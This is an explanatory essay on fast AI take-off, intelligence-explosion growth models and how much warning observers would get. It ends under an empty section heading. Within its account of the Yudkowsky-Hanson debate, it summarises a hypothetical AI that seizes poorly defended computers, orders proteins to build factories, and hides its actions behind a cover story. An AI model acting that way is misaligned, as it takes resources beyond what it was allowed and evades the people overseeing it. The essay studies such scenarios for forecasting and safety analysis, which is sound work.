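# Fast AI take-off and whether its predictions can be tested in time

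## What a fast take-off is and when it would be recognised

An AI take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast take-off lasts months or less, with little large-scale economic change beforehand. A slow take-off lasts years, and its effects are large and visible well before the most powerful systems exist. The speed matters for safety because it determines how long people would have to react. It also matters for forecasting, because if a take-off lasts only ten weeks, people who predicted it may not have time to prove they were right or collect on a bet.

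Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea behind a fast take-off to I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. An intelligence explosion is the usual proposed cause of a fast take-off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson use the word "foom" for the extreme version, in which one AI improves itself very quickly in one place.

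Writers disagree about how short a take-off must be to count as fast. According to the research project AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* classes a take-off as fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Most people would now call an eight-month take-off fast, but it is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

### Speed and arrival date

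Timelines are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. How long the take-off then lasts is a separate question, and people hold every combination of short or long timelines and fast or slow take-offs.

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-level ability across the board, has already arrived, but expects a slow take-off. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, Cowen wrote in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) that it was AGI, but predicted no great social event and no significant move in securities prices, because people would take a long time to use it properly. Two months earlier, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), Cowen had argued that unproductive sectors tend to grow as a share of the economy, that much of that share is governmental or depends on government subsidy, and that those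 sectors will adopt AI slowly and badly. By mid-2026, in the talk *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), Cowen expected human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect to a rise in growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%.

Conversely, someone could expect AGI in 2085 and superintelligence by the following spring without contradiction. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson estimates the speed of take-off assuming only that AGI comes by 2100. He gives about 10% to a take-off of under three months (a figure he flags as especially shaky), 25% to under a year, 50% to under three years and 80% to under ten. He measures take-off from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do all of them. Much of the disagreement over speed is about where to start measuring. If take-off instead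 runs from when AI can do 20% of AI research to when it can do all of it, the chance that it takes under a year drops from 25% to 10%.

Davidson also distinguishes a take-off in capabilities from a take-off in impact. Cowen's reasons are nearly all about impact, and a person could accept every one of them and still agree with Davidson's best guess that AGI would lead to superintelligence in less than a year unless humanity chose to go slower. That person would expect a laboratory to have superintelligence while the economy looked much as it did before.

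*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that people predictably hear "slow take-off" as "long timelines". But upheaval may begin sooner in a slow take-off than in a fast one, because weaker systems already change the world.

### Christiano's output test

The best-known attempt to make the distinction between slow and fast take-off measurable comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argued that a slow take-off was more likely, because somebody will usually manage a slightly worse version of a thing before anybody manages the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would still transform the world. He therefore counts a take-off as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single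 year.

Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years. World output now grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even the "slow" branch would mean faster world growth than any living person has seen. AI Impacts looked for past cases of the fast pattern, in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, a period for which estimates of output are mostly guesswork.

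The test can rule out a fast take-off early, but it can confirm one only once it has happened. If output grows by 19% a year for four years, and has never doubled in a single year, the prediction of a fast take-off is wrong, and this may be clear years before output first doubles in one year. Suppose instead that world output starts at 100 and grows 3% a year for four years, to about 113. Those figures fit a forecast of a fast take-off, of no take-off ever, and of a slow take-off that has not started yet. If output then jumps to 226 in the fifth year, that year's figures confirm the fast take-off, though nobody will compile them if it goes badly enough. No earlier year's figures could have distinguished the three forecasts.

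The problem remains even if technical progress is smooth. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, another LessWrong post, splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. The AI part can grow steadily for years but stay too small to show in the total until just before it dwarfs the rest. A commenter on the post gave a numerical example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much (with human output as 1, the total goes from 2 to 4). Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from almost nothing to parity, which together with ordinary human growth slightly more than doubled world output. The take-off therefore narrowly counts as "slow" by Christiano's criterion.

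If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, because the total then goes from 1.125 to 2.25. In the preceding four years AI added about 12% to the world economy, which could be mistaken for a good economic spell. This counts as a fast take-off under the criterion, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout. In this toy economy, a take-off counts as fast if AI output more than about triples each year.

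Christiano's expectations have changed. In *Paul Christiano*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if development did not slow down. World output has not come close to doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrives that soon and output then doubles within a year, the take-off will be fast by Christiano's own measure, although he had argued for a slow one.

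### Four dates and a usable window

If output is such a late gauge, people would need other ways to recognise a take-off, and they would again need to specify which event they are dating. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things that people mean when they ask how long is left, including the arrival of a particular capability, the first effects in the physical world, a visible AI takeover, and the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer change the course of events.

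For the question of whether anyone can test a forecast in time, four dates are enough. On one line they run:

first signal → insiders recognise it → markets recognise it → end point

The first signal is the day when evidence first exists that, in hindsight, pointed to the take-off. Insiders recognise the take-off when people at the AI companies accept that it is under way or near. Investors recognise it in the markets when they accept the same thing and trade on it. The end point is the day after which neither the answer nor the money matters, because people might by then be dead, unable to change course, or so rich that winnings are pointless. The end point may be a period rather than a single day, as Mowshowitz grants for the point of no return, but an approximate date is enough.

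A group's usable window is the time from when it recognises the take-off to the end point, so different groups can have different windows. Here are two invented timelines.

| | Timeline A | Timeline B |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | January 2031 | 1 March 2031 |
| Insiders recognise it | September 2031 | 2 May 2031 |
| Markets recognise it | March 2032 | 9 June 2031 |
| End point | March 2035 | 30 June 2031 |
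| Window for insiders | three and a half years | about eight weeks |
| Window for investors | three years | three weeks |

In timeline A, an investor who was right has time to sell, collect the money, and spend it on a house or on lobbying. Statisticians publish a dozen quarters of output figures. Governments have time to pass laws, and people who were wrong have time to admit it and change what they are doing.

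In Timeline B, a share sale in the United States still settles on the next business day, so an investor who sells on 10 June has cash on 11 June and nineteen days to use it before the end point. But official output figures for April to June would not appear until late July, so a bet on them would never be settled. Investors might also recognise the take-off only after the end point, which would leave them no time to act.

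### Why recognition might come late

Ord worries that AI which improves AI would raise capabilities faster than society can understand and respond, and would make the jump from one release to the next bigger. People learn about a technology partly from the harm done by its intermediate versions. If AI went from harmless to overwhelming in a single release, there would be no such versions to learn from, and the first warning would come when the take-off was almost over. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong.

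Secrecy delays outsiders' recognition of a take-off without changing how long the take-off lasts. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their research-automating systems internally first, so a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Existing reporting rules either cover this internal use poorly or don't specify what companies must report, and voluntary disclosure is patchy. Billy Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) presents a report on how companies pursue self-improving AI as a rare look inside.

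Publishing more only partly solves the problem, because outsiders also have to believe what is published. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported from inside Anthropic, and many forecasters promptly shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz was exasperated. He thought people should have updated months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. That seems a little harsh, since AI companies have obvious reasons to talk up their progress and it is reasonable to wait for an outside check. But waiting still leaves less time to act on the information.

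Researchers could still disagree about what the signs mean even with full disclosure. In November 2026 Patel recorded a conversation between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. That autumn, Chan and colleagues also judged that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible, while the futurist Ramez Naam made a sceptic's case in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

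We will know by the end of 2027 whether predictions of superintelligence by then were right. The start of an intelligence explosion will be harder to recognise, because nobody has agreed what it would look like. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to detect the onset, concede in a note that a precise definition is tricky and leave it to future work. Even people close to the AI companies cannot tell how far along the companies are. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, calling it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

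### What a trade or a bet needs

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically. Cowen relied on it in 2025 when he argued that prices already reflected rapid AI progress, so one more model should not move them. If the hypothesis holds, markets react to a take-off almost as soon as good public evidence exists, and signs of it should appear in share prices or in real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). The usual form of the hypothesis covers only public information, so it gives little reason to expect prices to reflect a take-off that is kept secret.

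A short position makes money when an asset's price falls. The investor borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. If the price rises instead, the possible loss is unlimited. A put option limits the buyer's loss to the premium, which is the price of the option, and pays out if the asset falls below a set price before a set date. Someone who pays $3 for the right to sell a share at $80 receives $30 if the share drops to $50.

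A put option expires on a set date, so a buyer who correctly predicts a collapse can still receive nothing. Suppose that in timeline B shares collapse on 9 June 2031, when investors recognise the take-off. A put that expired on 31 May, nine days earlier, would pay nothing. Even the collapse is not certain, since shares in the leading AI company might soar.

A bet between two people needs an agreed event, a date and a loser who pays. If they haven't agreed on the event, they will argue afterwards about whether it happened, as people already do about AGI. They need a date because otherwise the person who expects a take-off can keep saying "not yet" and never lose. The loser must also be alive, solvent and willing to pay while money still has value.

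## Yudkowsky's foom argument and the claim that warning comes late

Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion could begin with something much less conspicuous than the machine Good described, which surpasses everyone at everything. He set out his argument in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, and the two debated it again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both debates, and Yudkowsky restates his side more carefully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He called a rise "fast" if it took weeks or hours.

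### Self-improvement as reinvestment

If a bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the interest, the owner has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest instead, the interest earns interest and the total grows exponentially. In symbols, y = mt becomes dy/dt = my, where m is the rate of return, and the solution is y = e^(mt).

Yudkowsky compares human history to the first case. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains, but better brains did not make the selection process itself any better. People used those brains to build science and industry, but nothing they learned let them redesign their own neurons. An AI that does AI research could use each gain to improve the system that produces the next one.

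In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky concluded that a loop of self-improvement should either peter out or explode. He gave two examples of petering out. A compiler that optimises its own code gets faster once and then stops. Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that revised its own problem-solving rules, improved a few times and then stalled. A gentle take-off would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

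A reader of the post objected that the equation contains no such gap, because m can take any value. If m is 0.02 a year, y doubles in about 35 years, while an m of 5 doubles it in seven weeks, and every speed in between is possible. The reader is right about the equation, but Yudkowsky had already said that it doesn't describe a self-improving AI. The gap would have to come from returns that rise or fall as the AI improves, and the growth models of 2026 are attempts to estimate those returns.

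Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns stay high is human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so greater intelligence did not require exponentially more hardware. Evolution also did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is decent evidence against a barrier just below human level. It is weaker evidence about intelligence above human level, which no species has reached, though Yudkowsky replies that there is no known reason for the problem to become much harder just past human level.

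### Why a threshold could hide the start

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, a few inches at a time. Each time, the radiation rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the radiation kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000, until he shut the pile down.

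Whether the pile's reaction would sustain itself depended on k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, points out that the reaction fades when k is 0.9994 and grows without levelling off when k is 1.0006. Someone watching only the chart would have expected it to flatten again. Fermi knew it would not, because he had used a theory of neutrons to calculate that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so an AI project could cross its own threshold without anyone expecting it.

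Yudkowsky places this threshold well below Good's machine. Natural selection cannot write a computer science paper, yet it produced human intelligence, so a process can build a mind more capable than itself. His median guess was that an explosion needs much more than a self-improving compiler but significantly less than a sped-up John von Neumann who can think about many things at once. An AI at that level might be very good at computer science and still poor at manipulating people.

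A slow AI could also speed up simply by getting more hardware. *Hard Takeoff* describes a hypothetical AI that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned, so it appears to have stalled. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents computers, and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes its research only ten times faster, the planned improvements take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement also runs on the additional hardware.

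Yudkowsky expected the biggest jump to come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. One reader replied that if the intelligence explosion required that ability, people might have years or decades of warning. The reply has held up well, since people have been watching AI systems get better at programming for years.

### Why one project might pull ahead

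Suppose one project is seven days ahead of its nearest rival. The leader is about 1% more capable if AI capability doubles every year, but 128 times more capable if it doubles every day. Yudkowsky doesn't use this arithmetic, but he makes the same point that if capability rises steeply enough, a lead of days becomes large enough for the leader to shut its competitors down.

The argument also depends on the leading project's discoveries not spreading to its rivals. Poor countries can grow faster than rich ones because knowledge spreads between countries, but chimpanzees never caught up with early humans because none of the humans' genetic improvements reached them. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to be more like the chimpanzees and humans. AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that an improvement to one would be of little use to another, and the leaders might keep their methods secret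 anyway.

The AI would then turn its intelligence into physical power. In Yudkowsky's example, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build tiny factories. Hanson doubted that an AI could build what it needed undetected, but Yudkowsky thought it could invent a cover story.

### Hanson's case for broad and visible growth

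Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve the tools further, and keep the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding, and why anyone should find the plan more plausible for a small team of AIs.

Hanson's real-life test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it. He argued that besides a few key insights, most tools need thousands of small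 ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the winner of a technological race pulls ahead. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when past wins make further wins easier. It shrinks when competitors can see each other's work, share standards and buy from each other. Farming and industry spread much more evenly than earlier transitions such as the origin of life. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, and he expected the pattern to continue.

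Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better software helped the team a little but didn't change their brains. This is a fair reply to the one example, but it doesn't explain why an AI's improvements should need fewer small insights than everyone else's.

Hanson also expected fast growth, and has predicted a world economy with a doubling time between a month and a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such growth would begin in one place or across the whole economy. In a later passage that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson wrote that the local version looks "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot".

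### One year before the end

The two arguments imply different pictures of the world a year before AI becomes far more capable than humanity.

| | Yudkowsky's foom | Hanson's broad growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Steady progress, or an AI that seems stuck | Steady progress from many small improvements |
| Leading project | Possibly only days ahead | Slightly ahead, with rivals copying it |
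| AI's share of skilled work | Possibly small | Large and rising |
| World output | Growing about as usual | Growing far faster than usual |

The first two rows are nearly the same in both columns, so a close race between companies is little evidence for one view over the other. The last two rows differ, and a surge in output would favour Hanson. But ordinary growth wouldn't favour either view, as with Christiano's output test, because neither view includes an estimate of how far off the transition is.

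A foom gives few early signs because the AI may look unimpressive until it crosses the threshold, and afterwards it may move quickly or hide. But Yudkowsky's paper doesn't rule out warning signs. It says the time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence could be years, months, days or seconds, and he is greatly uncertain what signs of competence the AI would show. He includes the top warning sign of a foom in a list of things he would like to know but probably can't find out.

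That makes the theory harder to test, because it is consistent with both an eventful and an uneventful final year. If it firmly predicted an uneventful one, an eventful year would refute it.

### The fire alarm essay and Grace's reply

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives another reason why recognition would come late, this one about people rather than machines. It starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

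Yudkowsky argues that people all try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave, because everybody knows that everybody has heard it. He thought there would be plenty of warning signs of AGI but nothing that worked like a fire alarm, because people could always dispute what the signs meant.

He also gave historical examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he ran one. Most of the world first heard of atomic weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

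In the essay, Yudkowsky argues that researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work is with present tools, although the people who build it will have better ones. He adds that nobody knows how many insights are missing, and that a researcher who says AGI is imminent risks looking foolish. At a conference where most of a panel had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. He took this to mean that their confidence about AGI didn't rest on any detailed model of progress.

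Yudkowsky's historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because he picked cases in which experts were surprised. For every success like the Wright brothers', there may be several researchers who promised a breakthrough that never came. Fermi's case also counts against the claim that warning comes late. By December 1942 he could say which layer of uranium would start the reaction, and the public learned of the bomb in August 1945, so insiders recognised what was coming more than two and a half years before everybody else.

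Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She argued that a few minutes in a smoky room is a poor model for a years-long public argument in which people can talk and gather evidence. Real fire alarms often fail to get people out of a building, and people act on dangers such as climate change without any single alarm. Weaker signals can each make concern a little less embarrassing. Grace accepted that embarrassment can stop people from acting, but thought they could reduce it without waiting for an alarm.

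Events in autumn 2026 gave some support to both Yudkowsky and Grace. METR's report from inside Anthropic was the kind of partial alarm Grace described, yet Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagreed widely afterwards. Grace seems right that people can act without a fire alarm, and Yudkowsky seems right that experts may not agree beforehand.

### Whether the view can fail before the event

An uneventful year is only weak evidence for the foom view if rival views also predicted one. Suppose an uneventful 2026 has a 90% chance on the foom view and an 80% chance on rival views. Someone who started the year with 20% confidence in foom should then end an uneventful year with about 22%. If the rivals had instead predicted an economic surge by 2026, and so put the chance of an uneventful year at 30%, that confidence should rise to 43%. But Hanson had not committed to a date either.

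Years without a foom can also count slightly against the theory. Yudkowsky notes that AI research keeps reaching new combinations of intelligence and computing power without setting off an explosion. He suggests Laplace's rule of succession as a rough guide, which says that after n attempts without a success, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). After ten attempts without a foom, the eleventh has a 1 in 12 chance of starting one, but the chance that at least one of the next ten does so is still 48%. Someone who believes in foom can therefore worry less about each new system and still be very worried about the next decade.

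The fact that a foom hasn't happened yet doesn't refute the claim that one will happen some day. The reasons for expecting one are easier to test, because Yudkowsky and Hanson also made conflicting predictions about how people would build advanced AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate began, scores those predictions and finds that Hanson did somewhat better.

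Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about whether AI projects could share improvements. He expected their designs to differ so much that an improvement to one wouldn't carry over to others, but most leading developers now use the transformer, a type of neural network, and an improvement to it can help with language, speech and images. Some readers disputed part of this verdict, pointing out that finished language models still can't easily exchange what they have learned and that developers mostly retrain from scratch. That is a good objection about trade between AIs, but discoveries still don't stay inside one project, because researchers copy each other's methods all the time.

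Yudkowsky was also wrong about how much computing power AI developers would need. He guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind of roughly human ability. Perhaps a perfect designer could manage it, but actual progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power. The review also favours Hanson on how many insights superhuman AI would require. Yudkowsky thought it might be about ten insights away, or even one or two, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has credited GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to hundreds of little things.

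Yudkowsky had his successes too. Hanson thought well of Cyc, an attempt to build AI by entering facts into a database by hand, and thought computer copies of human brains were slightly more likely to arrive before AI than after it. Both predictions look poor. It is harder to say who was right about the importance of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without studying any human games, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written.

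All this counts heavily against the "brain in a basement" scenario, in which a small team finds a secret idea and overtakes the world on modest hardware. It counts less against a fast take-off inside a large company. Yudkowsky's 2013 list of triggers included someone with money applying an unprecedented amount of computing power to methods that scale. A company with huge data centres also has the hardware that the AI in *Hard Takeoff* had to steal, so a better algorithm could have a large effect at once.

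AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, but considers the question open. The evidence since 2020 is mostly about people improving AI with some help from AI. Because people still do part of the research, this evidence cannot show whether progress would fade or accelerate if AI did all of it.

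## How much warning the 2026 growth models allow

Yudkowsky's equation, dy/dt = my, holds the returns to self-improvement constant, so it leaves open whether progress would fade or explode. Chan and colleagues use a more flexible equation, which economists developed for research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. If software quality stays fixed, doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ. If the labour stays fixed, doubling A divides its growth rate by 2^β, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

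While people do the research, labour grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software also supplies more labour, because the same computers can run more or better AI researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that labour then grows in proportion to A, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and divides it by 2^β.

The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, determine which effect is stronger. If r is above 1, the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, software quality grows exponentially, as in Yudkowsky's equation.

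Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 and divides it by 2.01, which leaves it 1.31 times as high, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the estimated time software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. All nine take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

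If the doubling times kept shrinking at this rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months, and A would become infinite. Chan and colleagues don't expect this "blow-up", because r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. But the blow-up is a convenient stand-in for the end point of a take-off, since any useful decision would have to come before it.

### How well anyone knows r

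The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compared it with the pace of software progress in three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, which favours acceleration. But only the estimate for language models has a 90% interval entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error.

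Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. The transformer uses residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind language models.

Computing power is a bigger problem, because researchers need it to run experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that a 1% increase in computing power raises effective research input by about two-thirds of a percent. In an explosion driven by software alone, AI labour would grow quickly while computing power barely grew. Under a standard assumption about how the two combine, this divides every estimate of r by three, putting them all below 1. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

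A newer estimate, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is no more decisive. It drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. An explosion then requires two things. First, AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough, because otherwise the tasks left to humans hold everything up. Second, each unit of computing power has to produce more and more AI research, because otherwise a fixed stock of computers is spread too thinly across the automated tasks.

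AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough for an explosion, but the returns on efficiency are uncertain, estimated at 1.07 with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that varied all the inputs, 49% of runs produced an explosion, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of one. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ about tenfold, and this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

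The speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β, so even a precise value of r would not determine it. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than two and a half times as fast. That seems odd, since people working at the same time often duplicate each other's work, and both Tadepalli and Ord cap λ at 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, β is 0.72, each doubling takes 82% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

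In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop in which AI speeds up AI research can already sustain itself without more human labour or computing power. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, and it appears to be rising. Tracking this gain reliably would give warning before the explosion started, but the current estimate relies on reported speed-ups among AI engineers.

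### The four frictions

Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow or stop the feedback loop. Their equation includes only the first, diminishing returns.

A shortage of computing power or data could slow a take-off. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and they might get better at it. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of AI progress, but models can learn mathematics and programming from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers.

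Another friction is that some research tasks may be hard to automate. In theory, automating the other tasks fast enough can overcome this, but there are no data on which tasks would remain or how much they would slow the rest.

Finally, some processes are slow. A training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model after its main training, but it is unclear how much they can improve it this way.

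These frictions could also cause a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of AI development much more than others, which could produce "growth spurts" that later stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from 100 to 55, and an observer might reasonably conclude that an explosion had begun. But if AI then makes the same process a hundred times cheaper still, the total only falls to about 50.

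### When improvements arrive at random

Chan and colleagues' equation gives a single date for the blow-up. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the feedback but makes improvements arrive one at a time, after random waits that get shorter on average as the software gets better. In the paper's main illustration, each improvement doubles A. The first takes 4.5 months on average, and each later one takes on average 76% as long as the one before.

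In this model, whether a blow-up happens still depends on whether r is above 1, and randomness affects only the date. The average time to the blow-up is 19 months, with a 5% chance that it comes within 9.7 months and a 5% chance that it takes more than 31.9.

As the date approaches, the uncertainty about it shrinks in absolute terms but not relative to the time left. The average time left is always 4.22 times the current expected doubling time. When doublings take one month, the average time left is 4.2 months, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 months. When they take a week, it is 4.2 weeks, with a range from 2.1 to 7.1 weeks. The top of the range is always about 3.3 times the bottom, even for someone who knows every parameter exactly.

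Anyone planning a response therefore has to allow for the short end of the range. Suppose a safety measure takes twelve months to put in place and must be ready before the blow-up with 95% probability. Work on it has to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months, because 5.6 × 2.15 is about 12. The illustration begins with doublings of 4.5 months, so with these values, a government that waited until AI had fully automated AI research would start too late to meet the 95% target.

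Twelve months is a short time for an institution. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine in the United States. A key meeting on authorising it took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. They compare technology advancing ten times faster to a world in which it advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

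### How soon an observer could tell

Li and colleagues also calculate how long it would take to distinguish an explosion from steady exponential progress. Their observer records the waits between improvements and then decides, once, which of the two is happening. The two are hard to tell apart because the waits are random. In an explosion the third doubling takes 2.6 months on average, but under steady progress with an average wait of 4.5 months, 44% of waits are 2.6 months or shorter.

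For small improvements, the number the observer must see is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

The value of z depends on how much error the observer will tolerate. It is 1.645 if each kind of mistake may happen at most 5% of the time. The symbol ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next, and for doublings it is 0.39 × ln 2, or about 0.27. The formula then gives 3.19/0.418, or about 7.6, so the observer needs eight doublings. By then, about 11.5% (0.763^8) of the expected 19 months remains, or 2.2 months.

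The formula assumes small improvements, so it is slightly too optimistic for doublings. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives a 6.4% chance of error after eight doublings, so the observer needs nine. The observer then decides after 17.3 months on average, when progress is about ten times as fast as at the start. The average time left is 1.67 months, with a 90% range from 0.85 to 2.8 months.

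The warning is much longer if progress consists of many small improvements:

| Effect of each improvement on A | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Raises it by 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

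Yudkowsky and Hanson's dispute over how many insights advanced AI needs is therefore also a dispute about warning time. If Hanson is right that progress consists of thousands of small insights, the observer could recognise an explosion with most of the time still left. If most progress comes from a few large insights, as Yudkowsky expected, the observer might have only days. Li and colleagues treat the size of an improvement as a free choice because nobody can measure it.

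Li and colleagues' observer also has big advantages over any real one, because it sees every improvement immediately and knows both the normal rate of progress and exactly how much an explosion would speed it up. They suggest, but don't prove, that an observer who had to estimate the normal rate from the same data would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. That would take roughly fourteen doublings and leave about two weeks of warning. If the observer didn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of observations would be enough to detect every possible explosion, because a weak one looks almost the same as steady progress. However, a real observer could also use evidence that the model leaves out, such as what the AI systems can do.

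### The long wait when r is uncertain

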